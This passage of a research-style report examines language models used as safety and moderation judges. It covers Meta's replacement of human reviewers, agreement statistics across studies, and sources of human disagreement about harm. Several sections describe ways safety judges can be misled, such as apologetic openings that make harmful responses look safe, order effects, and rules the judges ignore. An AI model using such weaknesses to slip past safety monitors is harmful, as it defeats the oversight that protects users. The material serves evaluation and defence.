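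That is about 35 times cheaper, but the difference in accuracy is larger than the F1 scores suggest. If a judge wrongly flags as many safe videos as it misses unsafe ones, an F1 of 0.91 means it misses about 9 of every 100 unsafe videos, while 0.98 means it misses 2. The comparison may somewhat overstate the people's accuracy, because professional reviewers also produced the labels that counted as correct. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer ones may have narrowed the gap. A company could also have the $28 model judge every video and people recheck the 20% with the least certain judgments, which would cost around $220 in total.

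Besides paying to run the model, its users need people to write the policy, label a test sample and keep checking the results. Three human labels on each of 5,000 test posts would cost $1,875, more than the model's bill for a million posts. The savings are therefore large for a platform with millions of posts and fairly small for a researcher with a few thousand. There are no savings if the aim is to learn how opinion divides, because asking one model the same question 500 times doesn't replace surveying 500 people.

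Language models are fast enough for some uses that human reviewers couldn't handle on any budget. For example, a small guard model can check every chatbot answer before the user sees it, with barely noticeable delay.

### Consistency, policy changes and exposure

A model with its randomness turned off will usually give the same verdict each time it gets the same prompt. People are less consistent, especially when they are tired or rushed. Consistency makes a judge easier to test, because a company can run last month's posts through a new prompt and see which verdicts change. But consistent verdicts can still be wrong, and a model that misreads a phrase can misjudge every post that contains it, whereas a tired moderator's mistake may affect only one post.

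The same misreading can also occur on several platforms at once. *Algorithmic Gatekeepers*, a report by the European civil liberties law organisation ECNL, points out that most platforms fine-tune an existing model instead of building their own. One developer's training choices can therefore affect moderation on every platform that uses its model.

Prompted models have the clearest advantage over people and older software when the policy changes. CyberWell (2026), a non-profit that tracks online antisemitism, gives the example of an Instagram video of Hitler dancing in front of Auschwitz, with the text "6 million" and a juice box emoji. The emoji stands for Jews because "juice" sounds similar. Once a company knows about this code, it can add a sentence to the policy and apply it to every new post within minutes. Human moderators would need retraining first, and a conventional classifier would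 need to be trained again on new examples. But somebody still has to notice the code, and the new sentence could lead a model to wrongly flag posts about juice.

The remaining argument is that a model can look at disturbing material so that people don't have to. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights organisation, criticises automated moderation but considers this its main benefit. It adds that the people who train the models face much the same material. If models take over the routine work, people may also spend more of their time on the most upsetting cases, unless employers limit how many each person sees.

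### Meta replaces its reviewers

Meta is running the largest practical test of these arguments. It has used AI to detect spam and abuse for years, alongside human moderators from contractors such as Accenture, according to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026). In a 2025 statement quoted in WBHM's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, the company said that language models were beginning to outperform people "for select policy areas".

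In March 2026, Meta (2026) announced that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. It promised to switch only where the new systems consistently performed better than its existing methods. It reported that in early tests they caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. They could also work in languages spoken by 98% of people online, whereas Meta had previously covered about 80 languages. People would still play a key role in the riskiest decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts and reports to the police.

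By June, language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people, according to the Financial Times, which reported that this could save Meta billions of dollars a year. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) attributes these details to four people familiar with the plans and adds that human review of some types of content could fall by more than 90% by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, gives 90% as the target for review tasks as a whole. The headline refers to staff, but the figure is for tasks, and a company can automate 90% of tasks without dismissing 90% of its reviewers.

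RedUSERS's *Meta quiere moderar el 90% del contenido de sus redes con IA* (2026) reports that Meta first used Google's Gemini, then moved to its own model, which it trained on the decisions of human moderators. As Meta employs fewer moderators, it will have fewer new human decisions for training later versions, and fewer people to notice when users invent a new code or a word changes its meaning.

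Meta denies that cost is the main reason for the change and points to quality, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*. In November the company said that in its latest tests the new systems "make 13 percent fewer mistakes than humans" on average when enforcing against violating content, and found 10% more actual violations. The company's statement, which Harrison Dupré (2026) quotes in full in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, doesn't define a mistake, describe the sample, list the languages or explain who decided which verdicts were correct.

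A system can usually find more violations by flagging more posts, but it then wrongly removes more posts too. Taken at face value, Meta's figures show improvement on both counts, which suggests that the models judge better, not just more strictly. Still, a 13% reduction in mistakes is modest. If human reviewers got 10% of decisions wrong, the models would get 8.7% wrong. And if cheaper review leads Meta to check 20% more posts, 100 human mistakes would become about 104 (100 × 0.87 × 1.2), slightly more than before.

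The average may also hide languages in which the models do worse than people. Suppose that 90% of posts are in widely used languages and that people get 10% of decisions wrong in every language. If the models' error rate is 8% in the widely used languages and 15% in the rest, their overall rate is 0.9 × 8% + 0.1 × 15% = 8.7%. That is 13% fewer mistakes than people make, but speakers of the less widely used languages would face 50% more. Meta's results suggest that performance also varies widely between types of content. If mistakes in judging sexual solicitation fell by more than 60%, and Meta counted them the same way as in the overall figure, the improvement elsewhere must have averaged less than 13%.

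In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems missed nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. Affected users found it harder to reach anybody who could help. One employee said human reviewers were "kind of essential for making these nuanced decisions". The remaining staff worked in "skeleton teams". Accounts of the Guardian's report differ on whether the worst-hit teams had lost half or two-thirds of their members.

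bdnews24.com, a Bangladeshi news site, adds some numbers in *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. That is about six times as many per month. The increase is striking, but the group can count only the cases it learns of, and more people may have reported theirs as the issue gained attention. Nor does the count show how many of the takedowns were wrong, or whether a language model was responsible. Meta denies any political bias and says that users can appeal.

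The employees could be right about the failures they saw even if Meta's average is accurate. They deal with the cases that go wrong, so their accounts are poor evidence of how often failures happen, but better evidence than an overall average of where they happen. Some of the problems may also come from the layoffs, because even a model that makes fewer mistakes can leave users worse off if nobody is left to correct the ones it makes.

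### What the Oversight Board and EFF are asking for

The Oversight Board's leaders, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, responded within days of the March announcement in *Meta's Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*. They welcomed the prospect of fewer wrongful removals and better moderation in languages with little training data. They worried about sarcasm, coded language and fast-moving crises, and about models deciding what people may say "without human rights considerations necessarily at their core". They urged Meta to publish its test results, including how the models perform in different cultures and conflict zones. Meta's November statement contains no such breakdown.

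The Oversight Board's *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026) sets out a public consultation that opened on 1 October. The Board is asking how language models compare with older classifiers and human reviewers, when a system should pass a case to a person, and how outsiders could audit the system. The resulting guidance is meant for the whole industry. The Board will draw on early access to Meta's system, which gives it an advantage over most outside critics, but that access is confidential.

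In July 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) published eight recommendations on automated moderation. The first is that automated tools should help human moderators, not replace them. EFF also says companies should disclose when they use automation and audit it regularly for bias, especially in conflict zones and in languages with little training data. It asks lawmakers not to pass laws that in effect require automated moderation. One of its main pieces of evidence is a leaked Meta document, which reported that software for detecting terrorist content was wrong 77% of the time when it deleted nonviolent posts in Arabic. That software predates current language models, so the figure shows that automated moderation can fail badly in a particular language, but it doesn't measure how well newer systems handle Arabic.

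EFF also wants human moderators to decide every appeal promptly. In its March announcement, Meta mentions a continuing human role only for the most serious decisions, such as appeals against disabled accounts. Having people decide every appeal would use only a small part of the savings. If a model judges a million posts and removes 5% of them, and one in ten authors appeals, people have to review 5,000 cases. At five minutes each and $15 an hour, this costs $6,250, which is about ten times the $600 cost of using the model but a twentieth of the cost of having people label all million posts.

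## How well do model judges agree with people, and what misleads them?

The number of appeals that should succeed depends on how often the model was wrong, and published studies suggest very different error rates. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged whether chatbots had given useful help with harmful requests. Its verdicts on 185 responses agreed with one person's with a kappa of 0.86. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) asked 11 model judges which of two responses was safer. They agreed with people on only 62% to 71% of pairs, and on fewer than 60% when the subject was self-harm.

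Newer models probably explain some of this gap, since the 11 judges date from 2023 and 2024. But agreement also depends on the test. GPT-4o, one of the 11, agreed with people on 68% of pairs but has done much better elsewhere. In *MME-Safety* (2026), a test of chatbots that accept images, it agreed with the majority of human raters on about 94% of labels for the severity of harm in the test items (a kappa of 0.90) and about 92% of labels for the responses (0.79). In *IndicSafe*, Pattnayak and Chowdhuri (2026) found a kappa of 0.64 for GPT-4o on responses in 12 South Asian languages.

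Other studies from 2026 mostly report agreement somewhere in between. *ScopeBench* (2026), which tests whether chatbots know where a cultural norm applies, had GPT-5.5 and two people label 200 responses as appropriate, evasive or harmful. *Chain of Risk* (Li, Hou and colleagues, 2026) used two smaller models to score chatbots' written reasoning and final answers against 20 safety principles, such as privacy and child safety. The first check of the judge in *EUDAIMONIA* gave a kappa of 0.71, and a second check used more responses.

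| Study | Judge | Items checked | Human labels | Kappa, judge and people | Kappa, between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 185 responses | One person | 0.86 | Only one rater |
| *ScopeBench* | GPT-5.5 | 200 responses | Two people, disputes settled | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| *Chain of Risk* | Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash | 80 texts, 20 scores each | Three people | 0.71 (reasoning), 0.74 (answers) | 0.62 (reasoning), 0.68 (answers) |
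| *EUDAIMONIA*, second check | Claude Opus 4.6 | 180 responses | Two people per response | 0.65 | 0.73 |
| Pattnayak and Chowdhuri | GPT-4o | 3,000 responses | 18 people, disputes settled | 0.64 | 0.67 |

None of these judges is from the newest generation of models. *EUDAIMONIA* tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, both released in September 2026, as chatbots and used the older Claude Opus 4.6 to judge their responses.

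### Which items, and how many

Zhou and colleagues put extra unsafe responses into their sample of 185. This was sensible, because only about a tenth of the responses in the study were unsafe, and a random sample would have contained about 20 of them. But it tends to raise kappa, which is usually higher when safe and unsafe labels are more evenly balanced.

In a second comparison from the same study, the researchers had GPT-4o rejudge 250 responses, spread evenly over the chatbots and the different wordings of each request. The two models agreed on 95.2% of the responses, but kappa was only 0.67. One model flagged 21 responses as unsafe and the other flagged 19. The agreement rate implies that both models flagged 14 of the 26 responses that at least one of them flagged.

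Agreement percentages are even harder to interpret when a paper doesn't report kappa. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026), GPT-5.2 and human raters agreed on 97 of 100 randomly chosen responses. Kappa would be 0.94 if about half of those responses were unsafe, but around 0.68 if only about 5% were. With only 100 responses sampled, the true agreement rate could also be anywhere from about 92% to 99%.

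A single agreement figure can also hide behaviours that a model judges poorly, as *EUDAIMONIA* shows. The benchmark checks chatbots for nine kinds of unhealthy social behaviour, such as flattery or pretending to have a personal life. Its first check of the judge pooled 90 responses across all nine kinds, with only a few responses for some of them. The second check used 20 responses for each kind. Kappa between the model and people fell from 0.71 to 0.65 for Claude Opus 4.6, from 0.72 to 0.59 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and from 0.60 to 0.44 for GPT-5.4, while agreement between people barely changed.

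The judges did well when they had something definite to look for. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with people 97.5% of the time on whether a chatbot had invented personal details about itself. The three models agreed with people only 65% to 70% of the time on flattery, where a judge has to decide how much praise a message deserves, although people agreed with one another 90% of the time. GPT-5.4 did worst on tactics that prolong a conversation, agreeing with people 57.5% of the time, while people agreed with one another 95% of the time. These figures are rough because each is based on only 20 responses, but gaps that large are unlikely to be due to chance.

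### What the raters knew

Differences in instructions account for some of the low agreement that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found. Their raters were safety specialists who had studied a detailed rubric with many examples, whereas the model judges got a short prompt with two examples. The researchers also instructed the judges to call a tie when both responses were equally safe, but encouraged the raters to pick the higher-quality response. A judge that followed its instructions perfectly would therefore have disagreed with the raters on some pairs.

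This doesn't excuse all of the judges' disagreement with people. On prompts about child sexual abuse, two specialists agreed with each other on 97% of pairs, while the best judge matched the human verdict on 78%. The result for self-harm is less certain because it rests on only 108 of the 2,303 pairs. The best score there was 59%, which could easily be nine points too high or too low. All 11 judges scored below 60%, but that adds only limited support because they all saw the same 108 pairs.

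In *ScopeBench*, by contrast, GPT-5.5 used the same rubric as the two raters, and the researchers settled the raters' disagreements before comparing their labels with the model's. This removes careless mistakes, which improves the labels when raters are applying a rulebook. But if raters are giving their own views, it replaces a real difference of opinion with a single answer, and the judge gets no credit for agreeing with the rater whose label was rejected.

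Agreement scores also depend on what people see when they label. For *AICompanionBench* (2026), one annotator sorted 2,123 conversations with AI companions into nine categories. The combined predictions of six open models agreed with these initial labels with a kappa of 0.59. The annotator then reviewed the labels while seeing the models' predictions. Only the 0.59 measures independent agreement, because agreement with the revised labels would partly reflect the models' influence on the annotator.

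In *Chain of Risk*, the judges agreed with people slightly more than people agreed with one another. This can happen when a judge makes fewer errors than the people do. Suppose every item has a right answer, two raters each get 10% of items wrong, and a judge gets 5% wrong, all independently. The raters will agree with each other on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of items, and the judge will agree with each of them on 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86%. It can also happen without right answers if the judge's verdicts lie near the middle of opinion and the raters' verdicts are scattered around it.

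The study's sample is also smaller than it looks. Its 1,600 scores come from just 80 texts, and many of the scores must have been easy to assign, such as those for whether a text on weapons infringes copyright.

Most of the studies in the table have one to three raters per item, too few to tell whose views a judge comes closest to. In an early study with many more raters, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared GPT-4's safety ratings of chatbot conversations with ratings from DICES, a dataset in which Aroyo and colleagues had over a hundred people rate the same conversations.

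### Apologies and the order of responses

A judge can agree with people for the wrong reasons. Chatbots usually apologise when they refuse a request, so an apology is a good clue that a response is safe. A judge that relied on this clue would do well on most collections of responses, but would misjudge a response that apologised and then complied.

Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested whether apologies sway model judges by pairing each response with a copy that began with an apology. The two were otherwise identical, so the right verdict was a tie. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it preferred the apologetic copy minus the share in which it preferred the original, so an unbiased judge would score zero. Scores reached 98%, and GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic copy almost every time. GPT-4o scored 83% and Claude 3 Haiku 67%. Command R preferred the original more often, scoring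 −49%, and only Command R Plus came close to zero.

The researchers also ran a more realistic test, in which they paired responses from two different chatbots and added an apology to every response from one of them. This changed that chatbot's win rate by up to 15 percentage points. The effect is much smaller than when judges compared a response with itself, but it could still reverse the ranking of two chatbots with similar safety records.

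The order of the two responses mattered even more. Claude 3 Haiku tended to favour whichever came second, and swapping the order moved its results by 29 points. Asking the judge about each pair twice, once in each order, can reduce this problem. Extra length had almost no effect in the realistic test. Invented references made several judges less favourable, by up to 8 points, which is odd because safe answers about misinformation often cite sources.

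Checking how often a judge agrees with people would not have revealed its bias toward apologies. Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement with people of any single judge (71%) but also a strong preference for apologies (66%). Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement (62%) and was almost indifferent to apologies. To find the bias, a company has to test its judge on harmful responses that sound like refusals. A judge's accuracy on ordinary content also may not hold when people deliberately try to mislead it.

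These judges are old, so the size of their biases is weak evidence of how biased GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 would be. But the method is easy to repeat, and a developer that trains a chatbot on a judge's verdicts has particular reason to do so.

### Asking the same judge again

A model judge can give different verdicts on the same input even with the randomness turned off. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that most of their 11 judges almost always repeated their verdicts, but GPT-4 Turbo changed 5.7% of its verdicts between runs, Llama 3 70B 4.2% and GPT-4o 3.1%. One cause is that the software serving a model groups incoming requests differently each time, which slightly alters the arithmetic. This can change the verdict when the model rates two responses as almost equally safe.

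The changes mostly cancelled out, and no chatbot's overall win rate moved by more than one point. Such changes would matter more in moderation, where each verdict affects a particular person's post.

Zhou and colleagues did not find this problem in a related test. They sent each of 370 harmful requests to two chatbots five times, with randomness turned off, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge all the responses. One of the chatbots, DeepSeek-V3, worded 98% of its repeated responses differently, but the judge's safety verdict never changed. The judge's task was more clear-cut, though, because it had to decide whether a response gave usable help, not which of two responses was safer.

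Perfect consistency can also be a bad sign. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, asked six judges about the safety of 300 responses on matters such as credit scores and visa extensions, in English and five other languages. GPT-4o mini gave all 300 the same verdict in every language, which is completely consistent but doesn't help users distinguish safer responses from less safe ones.

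### Juries of models

In Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's tests, combining several judges by majority vote did little to correct their individual mistakes. The best-performing jury agreed with people on 70% of pairs, while its three members individually agreed on 62%, 70% and 71%. If the members' mistakes were independent, and each verdict were a simple choice between two options, the majority would agree with people about 75% of the time. A jury of the five larger models reached 71%, no better than Llama 3 70B alone.

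So the judges must have made many of the same mistakes, and voting can't correct a mistake that most of the judges make. Some of these apparent mistakes probably resulted from the different rules for ties, which every judge on the jury shared.

Juries did reduce the effects of wording and order. The researchers had picked the three-member jury partly because its members had opposing biases, with Llama 3 70B favouring the first response in a pair and Claude 3 Sonnet the second. This jury was much less sensitive than most single judges, but apologies and order still affected it. Assembling such a jury also requires knowing each member's biases beforehand.

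*Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?* (Atil, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) gives more direct evidence that models share views that people don't. Seventeen pairs of students gave three small chatbots prompts likely to elicit harmful content, then ranked the three responses to each prompt from least to most harmful, or marked responses as harmless. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 70B ranked the same responses by the same criteria. The researchers compared the rankings for 984 prompts using an overlap score, where 1 means the rankings are identical.

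The large models' overlap with one another was 0.70 to 0.79, but their overlap with the students was only 0.53 to 0.60. To check whether the students had been careless, two of the researchers ranked the responses to 85 of the prompts themselves. Their overlap was 0.66 with the students and 0.44 to 0.57 with the models. The models also called fewer responses harmful than the students did, so a company relying on the models might underestimate how much harm its chatbot does.

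Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a partial exception. On those 85 prompts, its overlap with the students was 0.67, about the same as the researchers' overlap with the students, but it agreed less with the researchers than the students did. The study does not explain why the models agreed so well. They may have learned similar ideas of harm from similar training data. Three models that agree may all be making the same mistakes, and only human labels can show whether they are.

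Model judges sometimes agree with people about as much as they agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk*, where models and people used a long rubric that described each score, kappa between the two model judges was 0.72 for reasoning and 0.75 for answers, almost the same as between the models and people. In *ScopeBench*, GPT-5.5 agreed slightly less with Claude Opus 4.7 (0.68) than with the settled human labels (0.72). A detailed rubric may make models rely less on assumptions they share.

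The models in some juries rarely agree with each other. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) used a jury of Qwen3.5 27B and two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B. Across about 280,000 responses, covering general ability as well as safety, all three agreed only 22% of the time, and pairs of them agreed on 36% to 53% of labels. For a label with two options, three coin tosses would all match 25% of the time. The study still based its main results on majority votes, which are weak evidence when the models agree so little.

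### Financial advice and violence

Judges have more trouble with some kinds of harm than with others. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared the 300 responses about regulated advice and automated decisions with 56 responses to requests involving violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. The six judges, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, answered six yes-or-no questions about each response.

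The judges agreed on whether the English responses were safe in about 92% of verdicts for violence and 74% for financial advice. The gap is far wider after correction for chance. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.60 for violence and −0.04 for financial advice, which means the judges agreed about financial advice no more often than expected by chance.

The researchers had no human labels, so they could measure the judges' consistency but not their accuracy. The disagreement is still a serious problem for users, because the judges can't all be right and the choice of judge may determine the result. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most of the advice unsafe, explaining that a language model should not give this kind of advice at all, while the other judges were far more lenient. Both positions are defensible. The prompt asked only whether the response was safe, and a written policy could have settled which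 position to apply.

The comparison also makes the judges look better at assessing violence than they are. The chatbot that produced the responses, GPT-4o mini, mostly refused the violent requests, and a refusal is easy to recognise. It answered the requests for advice, often in a single sentence, such as one predicting a credit score of 700 to 750. To fault such an answer, a judge has to detect that a warning is missing. In the examples the researchers read closely, Gemini 2.5 Flash was better at identifying what a response contained than what it left out.

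Rewording the advice also changed some verdicts. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write ten versions of each response with the same content but a different tone, length or order. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching safety verdicts 78% of the time, with an alpha of 0.34. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more consistent, with an alpha of 0.65. Some versions were deliberately more confident or more hesitant than the original. A judge could reasonably treat a confident prediction about somebody's credit as riskier than a hesitant one, so not every change of verdict was a mistake.

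### Languages other than English

Native speakers translated 500 prompts into 12 South Asian languages, including Hindi, Tamil, Odia and Urdu, and Pattnayak and Chowdhuri sent the translations to ten chatbots. GPT-4o sorted the 60,000 responses into safe, unsafe, refusal and ambiguous, and 18 bilingual raters labelled 3,000 of them. Kappa between GPT-4o and the raters was 0.64, close to the 0.67 between raters. It rose to 0.67 when the researchers gave partial credit for near misses, such as "ambiguous" instead of "unsafe". This is a respectable result for an older model working in languages with relatively little training data.

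In the study, a chatbot's responses to the same prompt in all 12 languages received the same label only 12.8% of the time. This was mainly because the chatbots gave different answers in different languages, but the judge's errors must have contributed. If a chatbot's 12 answers were all equally safe and the judge mislabelled 10% of answers at random, all 12 would get the correct label only 28% of the time (0.9^12). The chatbots may therefore be more consistent than the 12.8% figure suggests, and researchers would need to correct statistically for the judge's errors to find out by how much.

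Vishnubhotla and colleagues machine-translated the same responses into Hindi, Telugu and other languages. For violence, alpha among the six judges on the safety question was 0.60 in English, 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. The percentage of matching verdicts stayed close to 90%, so it did not show this drop. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 56 responses and the translations may contain errors. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a response unsafe in Hindi because it lacked a warning, but labelled the English original safe even though it lacked the same warning.

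Newer judges may do better, at least in widely used languages. Zhou and colleagues report kappas of 0.92 for English, 0.82 for Chinese and 0.81 for text that mixes the two, and conclude that the judge is equally reliable in all three. Kappa is about 0.1 lower outside English, but the other samples have only 55 responses each, so the difference could be chance. Models also have far more written material to learn from in Chinese than in Odia or Telugu, so good results in Chinese are weak evidence that judges work well in those languages.

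### New words and new rules

In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested whether 13 judges use the information in their prompts. The judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models trained specifically for safety. For one experiment, the researchers wrote 194 requests containing slang or references from after July 2024, which most of the models were unlikely to know. Adding a short explanation of the unfamiliar term raised the average F1 by 0.06, or about 10%, and brought some cheaper models level with the best ones. Irrelevant explanations barely hurt performance.

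This supports the claim that a one-sentence explanation can help a prompted judge catch a new code such as the juice box emoji. Explanations made no consistent difference on a separate set of requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, probably because most of the judges already knew the local terms.

Changing the policy worked much less well. The researchers kept the requests the same but declared, for example, that sexual content was acceptable, or that even neutral information about a sensitive subject was unsafe. The judges mostly stuck to the boundary between safe and unsafe that they had learned in training. Alloula and colleagues mention an earlier study of four judges in which some adapted when the definition of safety became more lenient.

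This casts some doubt on what the high kappas mean. Most rubrics for testing chatbots forbid roughly what the developers of large models already train them to avoid, so a judge could score well on such a rubric without reading it. The same judge might perform badly for a news organisation that permits graphic descriptions of war, or for a service in a country where requests about alcohol are forbidden. Testing the judge on a random sample of posts may not reveal the problem, because most posts will get the same label under the usual rules and the organisation's own. The organisation has to test the judge on posts that the two sets of rules treat differently.

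## Why do people disagree about what is harmful?

A written policy can settle which label a post should get, but people who give their own views have no such standard and often disagree. Suppose three people rate the question about tools used in self-harm, and only one calls it unsafe. That person may have clicked the wrong button. The question may also be unclear, because the raters can't tell who is asking or why. Or all three may understand it the same way but disagree about what a chatbot should answer. A company can correct a mistake and add context to an unclear question, but more checking won't remove a real difference of opinion.

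### Telling mistakes from real differences

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, adapt a model that survey researchers use for errors in people's answers. It splits each label into parts:

label = true label + difficulty of the item + the rater's usual tendency + momentary slip

A confusing item affects every rater's label for that item, a rater's strictness affects all of that rater's labels, and a slip affects only one label. For subjective tasks, a second version of the model gives each rater their own true label.

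If each person rates an item only once, a slip looks the same as a sincere minority view. Asking the same person again later helps, because a sincere view is more likely than a slip to recur. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) recommends this check because people should answer a subjective question consistently even when they disagree with each other. The researchers knew of no earlier work on hate speech annotation that had used it. However, a rater could be consistent by marking everything safe, so consistency doesn't prove that a rater is careful.

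Researchers can also ask people to explain their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four people label 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and explain each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all the explanations, including their own, without being told who had written them. The researchers counted a label as an error if everyone who had chosen it now rejected their own explanation for it. People rejected 11% of their own explanations. Removing these raised agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50, so much disagreement remained even among labels that people stood by. The same method could work for harm, but a rater who rejects an earlier explanation may have changed their mind after reading a colleague's argument.

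Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied why raters disagree using HateXplain, an existing dataset of 20,148 posts. Three people had labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal and highlighted the words that justified their choice. On posts where raters split between hateful and offensive, the researchers compared the highlights of each pair who chose different labels. In 58% of these pairs, at least half of the words highlighted by either person were highlighted by both. This suggests that many raters noticed the same things but had different thresholds for calling a post hateful. It doesn't rule out carelessness, because even an inattentive rater will notice a slur and might then pick either label.

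### DICES and agreement within groups

Three raters per post are too few to show whether different groups of people tend to rate posts differently. Aroyo and colleagues built the DICES dataset with far more. In its most detailed part, 123 people in the United States each rated the same 350 conversations, in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers then removed careless raters, partly by checking how often each person took less than half the median time of two minutes per conversation. The ratings from the remaining 104 people can still include occasional mistakes by careful raters.

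Accidental answers matter more in DICES than in a dataset with one question per item. Each rater answered 16 questions about harmful content, bias, misinformation and similar problems, and a single "yes" was enough for the conversation to count as unsafe. If a rater says "yes" by mistake on 1% of questions, about 15% (1 − 0.99^16) of the conversations they consider safe will be rated unsafe.

About 60% of ratings were safe, 33% unsafe and 6% unsure. In-house safety experts disagreed with the raters' majority verdict on 34% of conversations, and in most of these the experts said unsafe and the majority said safe. The experts define the guidelines for safety raters, so they may have been applying a stricter policy, not just noticing things that other people missed.

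Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, used DICES to test whether people in the same demographic group judge safety alike. Their method first measures agreement among a group's members with Krippendorff's alpha, then measures agreement between members and everybody else with a matching statistic. The ratio of the two is the group association index:

index = agreement within the group / agreement with everybody else

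An index of 1 means that members agree with one another no more than they agree with outsiders. To check whether an index could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the demographic details among the raters many times and recalculated the index each time. If few shuffled groups have an index as extreme as the real group's, the real index is probably not due to chance.

| Group in DICES | Agreement within the group | Agreement with everybody else | Index |
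|---|---|---|---|
| All men | 0.187 | 0.175 | 1.07 |
| All women | 0.160 | 0.175 | 0.92 |
| White men | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.26 |
| Latine women | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.20 |
| Black women | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.13 |
| White women | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.75 |
| Asian women | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.54 |

Neither gender nor age made a significant difference alone, but combining gender with race revealed several differences. White men agreed with one another unusually often, largely because they chose "safe" nearly three times as often as "unsafe". Asian women agreed more with people outside their group than with one another, so it makes little sense to treat them as sharing a view of safety.

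These results come from small groups, including only nine white men and nine Asian women. Of the groups in the table, only white men had an index that stayed significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. Even in the group that agreed most, alpha was 0.24, so a person's group is a poor guide to how they will rate a particular conversation. Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't fully separate disagreement worth keeping from disagreement caused by, for example, poor training.

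### PluriHarms and the share that traits explain

Li and colleagues collected more information about each rater for PluriHarms. They had a language model, DeepSeek-V3, write 11 versions of each of several thousand requests, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful. An algorithm then picked 150 of the 62,612 versions, mostly from the middle of the range. The researchers recruited 108 people and excluded eight who failed attention checks. The remaining 100 rated the harm of every selected request from 0 to 100, assuming that the chatbot would give a helpful and accurate answer. The researchers gave them a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100.

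The raters agreed about extreme cases, giving three clearly harmful control requests an average rating of 92 and three harmless ones an average of 7. For the 150 main requests, features such as a connection with crime or self-harm explained about 27% of the variance in ratings. Raters tended to give higher ratings to requests involving direct physical danger or harm to children, and lower ratings to those involving psychological or social harm.

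The raters' own traits, which included ten demographic characteristics and three broad psychological factors, explained much less, about 2%. The psychological factors were derived from questionnaires on topics such as values, morality and empathy. People with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ratings, as did frequent users of social media. Raters who were more educated, male or liberal gave lower ratings. Allowing traits to interact raised the share to about 7%. For example, ratings differed more by politics among people with more experience of online toxicity.

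Traits that explain 2% of the variance in ratings can still reflect a consistent difference between raters. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 30 points (an invented figure). Traits that explain 2.3% of the variance then shift a typical rater's expected score by 30 × √0.023, or about 4.6 points. A rater whose traits predict unusual strictness might therefore average 59, and one whose traits predict unusual leniency might average 50. If their ratings follow a bell curve, the strict rater will score 24% of requests above 80 and the lenient rater 16%. A company that blocked requests scoring above 80 would block about 50% more of them if it used the strict rater's scores instead of the lenient rater's.

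Because raters' traits explain only 2.3% of the variance, they are almost useless for predicting a single rating. Guessing the overall average would typically be off by 30 points. Knowing the rater's traits would reduce this error to 30 × √(1 − 0.023), or about 29.6 points, and adding interactions between traits would reduce it only to about 29. A method that uses only demographics has even less information about the rater, because the traits in PluriHarms also included psychological factors. Li and colleagues found that models predicted a person's ratings better when given examples of that person's earlier ratings.

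Traits explain such a small share of the variance partly because the requests in PluriHarms ranged from harmless to harmful, so much of the variance was bound to come from the requests themselves. Traits might explain more in a set of only borderline cases. However, the evidence for some of the trait effects may be weaker than it looks, because the statistical model allowed for differences between requests but not for each rater's general strictness. It therefore treated one person's 150 ratings almost as if they came from 150 people, so a few unusually strict raters could have produced an apparent effect of education or politics.

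### Beliefs, experience of abuse and country

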